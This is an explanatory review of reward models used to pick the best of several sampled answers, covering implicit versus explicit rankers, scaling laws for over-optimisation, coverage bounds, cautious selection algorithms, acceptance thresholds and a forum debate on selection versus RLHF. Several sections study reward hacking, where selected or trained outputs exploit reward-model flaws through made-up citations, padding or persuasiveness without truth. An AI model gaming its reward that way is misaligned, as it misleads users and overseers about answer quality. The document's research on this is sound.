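Li and colleagues prove that when two answers are compared, the predicted probability that one is better differs from the expert's by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, $H = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for answers of ordinary length unless the model is almost perfect.

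### The measured accuracy of the endogenous reward

The experimental results are better than this theory suggests. On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, against 64.6% for the best of the three judging prompts. Both methods used the same weights, so this gap is the strongest evidence that how a score is read out matters. The endogenous reward also slightly outscored the strongest trained reward models in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 70.1% and Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward at 69.5%.

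It is weak evidence about untuned models, however, because the network was the instruction-tuned Qwen, and its ability to rank may have come from that tuning. Accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The trained models did only slightly better on mathematics and code.

The score in the experiment also differed from the one in the proof. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that started at 1, fell by 7% per token and stopped falling at 0.03. In a 300-token answer, the first 49 tokens carry about 65% of the total weight. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score is not equivalent to log-likelihood and the guarantee does not cover it. Favoring the opening may work well on safety questions because a refusal usually shows in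 the first few words, but an error in a proof or program can come anywhere.

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They computed the rewards from the model's original weights, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The model could improve this way without being good at judging answers. Without the weighting, the answer with the highest reward is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so training may have helped by making it stick to its most probable solution. In the researchers' example, the original model switched to Python code and made up the program's output, and the trained model did not. They warn that this training might reinforce a model's factual errors, but they did not test for it.

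### Token probabilities or a dedicated output

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested the effect of the readout directly. They trained pairs of rankers from the same starting network, on the same human or AI preferences and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In an explicit reward model, a dedicated output layer computes the score from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that summarises the prompt and answer. In an implicit reward model, the score comes from token probabilities:

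$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward that DPO trains. The two types can fit the training pairs equally well and still differ on answers with new wording. In the invented example below, a ranker learns from a single comparison that "Yes" is better than "No". Training raises the logit of "Yes" by one and lowers the logit of "No" by one. Suppose the explicit model's hidden representation places "Yes" close to "Sure" and "No" close to "Nope".

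| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score (β = 1) | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | +0.67 | +2.0 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 | −2.0 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 | +1.8 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 | −1.8 |

Probabilities have to add up to one, so making "Yes" more probable makes "Sure" less probable, even though the two words mean the same thing. "Sure" and "Nope" end up with equal implicit scores, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance. The explicit model ranks them correctly because its score depends on the hidden representation, which reflects meaning. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that when answers are one token long and training leaves the hidden representations fixed, an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on answers it has not seen, while an explicit model can do much better.

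With longer answers, training can push the score of a paraphrase in the wrong direction. Researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rankers both ordered the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rankers were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, preferring the wrong answer almost every time.

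Larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and here training changed the whole network.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
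| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Best-of-n compares answers to one prompt that often differ more in wording than in subject, so the tests with new wording are the most relevant. If the explicit ranker's 75.2% accuracy and the implicit ranker's 64.6% carried over to a generator's own samples, the earlier formula would give quality gains of about 1.3 and 0.8 standard deviations, respectively, from 16 samples. The implicit ranker would need roughly 260 samples to match the explicit ranker's gain. The implicit ranker did lead by ten points when chat-trained rankers judged mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this exception. A developer who expects unfamiliar subjects should test both types.

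The researchers also showed that a model can learn to rank answers it cannot write. This contradicts a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. The researchers trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit ranker identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, but could not produce a single correct route itself.

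These results weaken the case for reading a reward from token probabilities, but they support the idea that pretraining supplies much of the necessary knowledge. In the agree-or-disagree experiment, Razin and colleagues found the direction in the hidden representations that best separated the training answers. That direction ordered about 97% of the paraphrased pairs correctly in models without instruction tuning, and all of them in tuned models. The untuned models already represented the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and a few labelled examples were enough to find it. The experiment gives little evidence about differences in quality between two competent essays, which are much subtler.

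### Early trained rankers

A 2021 study by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic was an early comparison of trained rankers with imitation models, which learn by supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The imitation models ranked answers by average log-probability. The rankers learned from pairs of better and worse answers and had a dedicated output for ranking.

The rankers did much better than the imitation models on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as choosing the better summary or the most sensible continuation of a story, and their lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks with only right and wrong answers. In one such test, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests and had models rewrite them. They then trained imitation models on the correct versions and rankers to tell correct versions from incorrect ones.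 Both were about equally good at picking working code from up to 100 samples. The researchers suggest that the imitation models were unusually strong here because they had already seen a great deal of Python.

They attribute the difference to imitation's poor use of graded data. Imitation must either discard all but the best answers or learn to reproduce mediocre ones, while a ranker learns from both answers in every pair. But the 2021 rankers differed from the imitation models in both training data and readout, and Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments show that the readout alone can account for ten points. Some of the advantage that seemed to come from comparisons may therefore have come from the rankers' dedicated output.

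Askell and colleagues also tried a ranker that needs no human judgements, a discriminator trained to tell human text from model text. It ranked answers worse than the language model's own probabilities did. They argue that it is the wrong tool for ranking even when it works perfectly. If human and model texts are equally common, the ideal discriminator gives a text $t$ the score

$$D(t) = \frac{P_{\text{human}}(t)}{P_{\text{human}}(t) + P_{\text{model}}(t)}$$

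Suppose people give an ordinary answer 20% of the time and the model gives it 25% of the time, while people give a strange answer 0.2% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time. The discriminator scores the ordinary answer 0.44 and the strange one 0.67, although people give the ordinary one 100 times as often, because it measures which texts the model underproduces. Multiplying the model's probability by $D/(1-D)$ recovers the human probability, and this combination improved on the language model in their test. But it still ranks texts by how often people write them, which is the same problem as before.

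LaMDA, from 2022, used a single network to generate and to rate. Crowdworkers labelled replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe, and Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict these labels as the next token after a reply and the name of the attribute. To choose a reply, the system discarded candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold, then returned the one with the highest value of

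$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A bland reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 3.35 and ranks below a livelier one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which scores 3.8. Rating took little extra compute because the network had already processed the conversation and the reply, and needed to process only a few more tokens. A separate reward model has to process the conversation and the reply again.

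In the 137-billion-parameter model, tuning for quality and safety raised the share of sensible replies from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific replies from 49.8% to 77.1%, and safe replies from 88.0% to 94.6%. Better ranking can't explain all of this improvement, because Thoppilan and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator on 800,000 turns of dialogue, which they had filtered from 2.5 million using the trained ratings.

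Later RLHF systems such as InstructGPT replaced yes-or-no labels with comparisons and usually kept the reward model separate. Generative reward models have since returned to LaMDA's method of using the probability of a verdict token as the score. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for generative ones trained on preferences. A trained verdict token therefore avoids the weakness of implicit reward models, which comes from scoring an answer by the probability of its own tokens.

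### How much judging data a ranker needs

The labelled data can be small compared with the pretraining data. Thoppilan and colleagues put LaMDA's annotated data at less than 0.001% of its pretraining data, which was still 6,400 labelled conversations for quality and 8,000 for safety. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 160 examples, which brought its predictions closer to GPT-5.4's scores. The gains were modest because the untuned model's predictions already agreed fairly well with those scores when its prompt included a few examples.

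Public data can replace some of the expensive labels. Askell and colleagues first trained rankers on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange votes, Reddit votes and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, then on a small set of comparisons for the task at hand. With 500 task-specific pairs, the public-data stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, and it still helped, though less, with 5,000. It helped even when the public data had little in common with the task, as with Stack Exchange answers and summaries.

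Labelling each text in the public data as good or bad gave about 5% higher accuracy than training on the original rankings when there were only 500 task-specific pairs, and about 2% higher with 5,000. The researchers think this is because a detailed ranking from one website can conflict with what labellers want elsewhere, so the model has to unlearn it. The extra stage worked well only if the model was also trained to predict the next token in the better texts. Without that, it eventually did worse than a ranker that had skipped the stage, possibly because it had learned shortcuts such as judging a text by its length.

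## What goes wrong when the reward model is imperfect?

An answer can get the highest score because it is the best or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers a program draws, the more likely one of them is to have a score far above its true quality, and best-of-n will return that one. Beyond some n, the true quality of the selected answers can therefore fall while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and a developer who looks only at the scores cannot detect it.

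### How selection picks out errors

A reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly, and on average half of the winner's lead in score comes from better quality. The highest-scoring of 4 answers is then on average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and its score is too high by the same amount. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, both figures are 2.3. Quality and the overestimate both grow with n, so with errors of this kind extra samples may waste compute but don't make the chosen answer worse on average.

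Quality falls when the reward model makes much larger scoring errors on a few rare answers than on the rest. In the invented example below, one answer in 1,000 contains a made-up citation. The reward model scores these answers above all others, although their true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. Among the other answers, it orders 70% of pairs correctly.

| n | Chance that the winner has a made-up citation | Average true quality of the winner (standard deviations) |
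|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.6 |

The average score keeps rising as n increases, but quality peaks at around n = 64. At n = 1,000, the user would be better off with a single random answer. An ordinary test of ranking accuracy would probably miss the flaw, because only 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include an answer with a made-up citation.

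### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality across many values of n would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality.
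2. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods. The researchers fitted a curve to each, using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

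$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means over-optimisation starts sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

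The best-of-n curve is fairly flat around its peak. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, and it is 1.15 with 64 samples and 1.16 with 60,000. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping well short of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the smaller one, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

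Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point in the rise and fall of the true reward, partly because training can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy score. Reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first, but later reached a higher peak. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether training on a flawed reward fails worse than selecting with one.

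The researchers link their results to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Independent random errors can't explain the fall, for the reason given in the first example above.

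The paper shows which answers a small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it chose a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would rate the sponge higher. The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model also makes mistakes, as it did here, and the fitted curves leave out any harm from selecting answers that exploit them.

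### How much more data helps

Training a reward model on more comparisons makes it harder to exploit, but with steeply diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well,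 so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula $\sqrt{\log M}$.

They also derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward from a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K the KL divergence and p the chance that any given answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

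The model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, so a comparison helps to judge only the answers it includes. Real reward models learn patterns that apply to new answers, so the limit is more useful as a guide to how n should grow with the data than for calculating n.

### Coverage

The damage that a given amount of error can do also depends on how rare good answers are. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures this with a coverage coefficient:

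$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\pi^*$ is a better distribution of answers that the developer would like to match. If $\pi^*$ contains only the best sixteenth of the reference model's answers, each of them becomes 16 times as probable and C is 16. A higher C means that the reference model covers good answers less well.

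The paper measures the reward model's error as the average squared difference between its score $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$, over answers that the reference model typically gives:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right]$$

The researchers prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the average true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at least

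$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The result holds for C of 16 or more. With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1, which is a tenth of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. The formula has this form because the average error can be small even when the error on the best answers is large. For example, if the squared error is 0.16 on the best sixteenth of answers and zero on the rest, the average is 0.01. The reward model would then look accurate on typical answers, but its scores for the best ones would be wrong by 0.4.

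For plain best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper bounds the shortfall by

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include good answers. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable, so errors on a small share of answers matter more. With ε² = 0.01, the second term is 0.4 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 64. The researchers also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at this rate, so the term isn't just a weakness of the proof.

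Even with the best possible n, the shortfall of best-of-n can exceed the lower bound. Its worst-case shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ eight times smaller would therefore reduce the worst-case shortfall only fourfold, but the lower bound eightfold. The gap arises because n controls both how widely the program searches and how strongly it favours high scores, so a developer can't widen the search without also increasing exposure to the reward model's errors.

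### A pessimistic alternative

The same paper proposes an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two by adding a setting β for how strongly to favour high scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$, choosing the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference model.

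For example, if a model's answers are equally likely to score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 1.0 and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. With enough samples, the user gets an answer scoring 1.0 about 75% of the time and one scoring 0.6 about 25% of the time. With a large n, best-of-n would return an answer scoring 1.0 almost every time.

This restraint limits the harm that overrated answers can do. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, no answer can become more than six times as probable. An overrated type of answer that makes up 0.1% of the model's output would reach at most 0.6% of users, however many samples the program draws. With the best β, the algorithm's worst-case shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but that β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

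The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy compared with single answers from the generator, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
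| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n was worse than no selection, and the pessimistic algorithm avoided that loss but did not clearly improve on single answers. With the two larger reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison favours the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers tuned β for it but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments.

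The theory predicts a small difference on tasks like this one. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method when no answer has to become much more probable than the others. If a tenth of a model's answers are correct, the ideal distribution makes every correct answer ten times as probable, and no answer needs a larger increase. Essays and conversations have many degrees of quality, so the ideal distribution may have to make a few answers enormously more probable.

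### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block's more favourable verdict on best-of-n rests on measuring win rate instead of average reward. With $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ as the share of typical pairs that the reward model misorders, they prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$$

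plus a term for good answers too rare to turn up in n draws. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method using the same samples and scores can improve on well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a large loss in reward can mean only a tiny loss in win rate. If one method always returns an answer at the 99th percentile, with a true reward of 1, and another always returns one at the 99.9th percentile, with a true reward of 10, they beat single draws from the reference model 99% and 99.9% of the time. The second method's average reward is ten times higher, but its win rate is less than one percentage point higher. The cases that make best-of-n suboptimal in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* rely on rare answers with unusually high rewards. Where answers are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are effectively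 equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n close to optimal.

Win rate is less suitable when a few answers could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a dull one each count as a single loss.

In both analyses, best-of-n over-optimises when n is too large. Neither gives developers a usable limit on n, because the bounds cover the worst case. For a ranker that misorders 30% of pairs, Sriraman and Block's bound on the difference between two win rates already exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, at n = 4. Real rankers of this accuracy often work well at much higher n, because their errors are rarely arranged in the most damaging way.

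Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. It draws N answers and picks one at random from the top-scoring 1/M of them. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, it picks from the top 63. In the example of made-up citations, it returns one about 1.6% of the time, the same as best-of-16, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-1,000.

The variant needs a well-chosen M, just as best-of-n needs a well-chosen n, and its extra samples add little. By the ranker's scores, the 1,000 samples in this example give a win rate of about 97%, compared with 94% for best-of-16. The researchers expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common where a developer doesn't need performance to hold up at large N. They prove that the pessimistic algorithm can do far worse than their variant by win rate, but they didn't test either in experiments.

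### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually start choosing a reward model by looking at its accuracy on a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between this accuracy and best-of-16 performance. That is high enough to draw up a shortlist, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in best-of-16 performance between reward models unexplained.

The correlation is also a poor guide to results at much larger n. In the example with made-up citations, the flaw hardly matters at n = 16 but ruins the results at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found some evidence, though, that general accuracy still matters at n = 1,000. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold scores, whatever their size and training data. They call this evidence weak, and all their proxies had learned from the same gold model. A developer who plans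 to use hundreds of samples should therefore test the ranker at that n, on answers from the actual generator.

### Choosing n

Such a test needs a measure of quality other than the ranker's score, because that score can keep rising after quality starts to fall. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this on GSM8K, using a version of the OASST reward model as the ranker. For three different generators, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

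The obvious solution is to run best-of-n at several values of n and have people judge the results, but this requires new judgements for each n. Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one rated answer per prompt, which a company may already have from user feedback. In its basic form, the method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, draw more answers from the same generator and score them, to estimate the share u that score below the rated answer.
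2. Multiply the rating by $n u^{n-1}$, the factor by which best-of-n changes the answer's probability.
3. Average the results over all prompts, which gives an estimate of the true quality of best-of-n.

The same extra answers work for every n, and the method doesn't need the generator's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

The estimates become noisy at large n because few rated answers resemble the ones that best-of-n would select. With 1,000 rated answers and n = 256, only about ten are in the top 1% for their prompt, but they receive about 92% of the weight. To reduce the noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts ratings and use the real ratings to correct its errors. Without the predictions, the confidence intervals at n = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

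They propose two rules for choosing n from these estimates. One picks the n with the highest estimated quality. The more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over n = 1 for each candidate n, and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it sets n to 1, which turns selection off. In a test with a strong generator, Qwen3.5-4B, and the weak OASST ranker, always using n = 256 often gave worse results than n = 1. Both rules chose a harmful n less often, and the cautious rule did so least often.

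GSM8K is a favourable test because a program can check each answer exactly, while human ratings of conversations are much noisier. The rules also use one n for all prompts, although performance may peak at a much smaller n for some prompts than for others.

A small set of labelled examples can also improve the score itself. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine scores from several models and use 200 labelled examples to set each model's weight. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, they paired a model with an artificial ranker whose accuracy they could control. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the ranker's weight became negative, so the system treated a high score from it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

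Wang and colleagues selected answers to GSM8K problems using a weighted combination of the length-normalised log-likelihoods of four small language models. Single answers from one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, were right 43.7% of the time. The best ordinary best-of-n baseline raised this to 59.4%, and the weighted combination raised it to 62.8%, averaged over n from 20 to 200. Much of the improvement probably came from Phi-3.5-mini, a stronger model whose score had by far the largest weight. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the answers, the combination did no better than the best baseline.

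### When every answer is poor

If all n answers to a prompt are bad, best-of-n still returns one of them, even when n is well chosen. A reward model trained on pairs of answers has no fixed zero point, so its score doesn't show whether an answer is good enough.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting labellers reject all the answers to a prompt. They fix the score of rejection at zero and train the reward model to predict the labeller's choice:

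$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. If two answers score 1.0 and −0.5, the predicted chances are 63% for the first, 14% for the second and 23% for rejecting both. If an answer scores above zero, a labeller shown only that answer would accept it more often than reject it. The standard for acceptance can vary with the prompt, since labellers may reject a small factual error in a medical answer but tolerate one in a story.

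Labellers for an earlier public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could also mark both answers as invalid, but the dataset's creators removed those examples before training. Rho and Lee argue that removing them discards the information a reward model needs to recognise an unacceptable answer.

With an acceptance threshold, a program no longer has to draw all n answers at once. Rho and Lee's version draws small batches and stops as soon as an answer scores above the threshold. If it reaches its sampling limit without finding such an answer, it can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. A stricter threshold makes the system more reliable but slower, because the program usually has to draw more answers before it can stop.

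With a strict threshold, the method made 70% fewer false acceptances (cases where the system passes an unacceptable answer) than ordinary best-of-n, and with a lenient one it was over 22% faster on average. These figures come from a single narrow task based on the sentiment of IMDB movie reviews. Sentiment is much easier to judge than an answer's accuracy or safety, so the results show that the method can work but give little indication of how well it would do in a general chat service.

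An imperfect threshold also becomes less reliable as n grows. In Rho and Lee's tests of ordinary best-of-n, false acceptances more than doubled between n = 1 and n = 32. Suppose every answer to a difficult prompt is unacceptable and the reward model wrongly passes 2% of such answers. The user gets a bad answer 2% of the time with one sample, but with 32 samples at least one passes 48% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 2%, the threshold would have to pass only about one bad answer in 1,600, which would make it reject more good answers too. The same arithmetic applies to a separate safety filter.

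## Is choosing among samples safer than training on the same reward?

Best-of-n is safer than RLHF in one respect, whichever reward model is used, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable as before. RLHF has no such limit. If a generator gives a dangerous answer once in a million draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million responses, even if the reward model always scores it highest. Researchers disagree about whether selection would still be safer if both methods had to produce equally useful answers, and much of the disagreement is about what training does to a real network.

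### The case for selection

Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, wrote that RLHF seemed no worse than other ways of making a model useful, such as generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best. A commenter called davidad replied with an argument in four steps:

1. Human feedback is wrong in systematic ways. For example, raters approve of an impressive invented explanation more than of "I don't know".
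2. A model trained to predict text preserves some of the correlations in that text between what raters look for, such as seeming well reasoned, and what they actually want, such as agreement with known facts.
3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break these correlations, because only what raters look for earns reward.
4. Selecting among finished outputs preserves the correlations, so the chosen answer is more likely to have the qualities that raters thought they were selecting for.

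For example, suppose informative answers tend to be long and raters like long answers. The longest of 16 answers is then likely to be one of the more informative ones, but a model trained on the same ratings can learn to get the same rating by padding its answers.

Erik Jenner, another commenter, suggested that this could happen because the computations in a network that make answers true may be partly separate from those that make people rate them highly. Training could strengthen the second kind without strengthening the first, while choosing among samples changes neither.

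In Jenner's example, an answer's rating X and its true quality Y, both in standard deviations, have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. By the earlier formula, picking the highest X among 1,000 answers raises X by about 3.2 and Y by 3.2ρ on average, or 1.6 if ρ = 0.5. Training could instead raise the mean of X by 3.2 and change nothing else, in which case ratings rise just as much but average quality stays the same. Jenner claimed only that changing a model's parameters can destroy a correlation in a way that selection cannot, not that RLHF makes this particular change.

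Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small model in which training does destroy it. The generator mixes three components. One makes answers both true and persuasive, another makes them only true, and the third makes them only persuasive. The reward measures only persuasiveness, and the components' weights must add up to 1. The table below uses invented numbers. The initial weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the components have average strengths of 1, 1 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

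| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Training the weights | 1.20 | 0 |

Training puts all the weight on the third component because that component adds the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. Selection raises truth as well as persuasiveness, because the most persuasive samples tend to be those with a strong first component.

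Paul Christiano objected that the example's assumptions guarantee its conclusion. The weights have a fixed total, so the trained generator cannot become more persuasive and more truthful the way selection can. Marks was also sceptical of the example, doubting that it explains the over-optimisation people observe in RLHF, because over-optimisation also occurs with best-of-n and the example does not reproduce that.

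### Training can also preserve the correlations

Shlegeris's reply to davidad relied on the KL penalty that developers usually add to RLHF. With this penalty, perfect training reweights the original model's answers by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, as described earlier. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prove this result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and interpret it as Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence. The original model's probability for each answer is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence about which answers are good. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is 2 higher than A's. With β = 1, perfect training multiplies the odds of B by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 45%.

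Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, fully optimized reinforcement learning produces a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that RLHF with a penalty trains a network to approximate the original model's distribution, updated to reflect the reward, while filtering methods approximate such a distribution by sampling from the original model and discarding outputs.

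The formula is a reply to davidad's third step, at least for ideal training. The factor depends only on an answer's score, so two answers with equal scores keep the same relative odds. If 70% of the original model's answers with a certain score are true, so are 70% of the trained model's answers with that score. The same holds for best-of-n, whose factor $n u^{n-1}$ also depends only on the score. The two methods can still differ in how much probability they give to each score.

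In Jenner's example, the KL-penalised optimum that raises X by 3.2 also raises Y by 3.2ρ, exactly as selection does. This change adds about 5.3 nats of KL divergence. Shifting X alone adds 7.0 nats when ρ = 0.5, so the penalty is smaller for the change that preserves the correlation.

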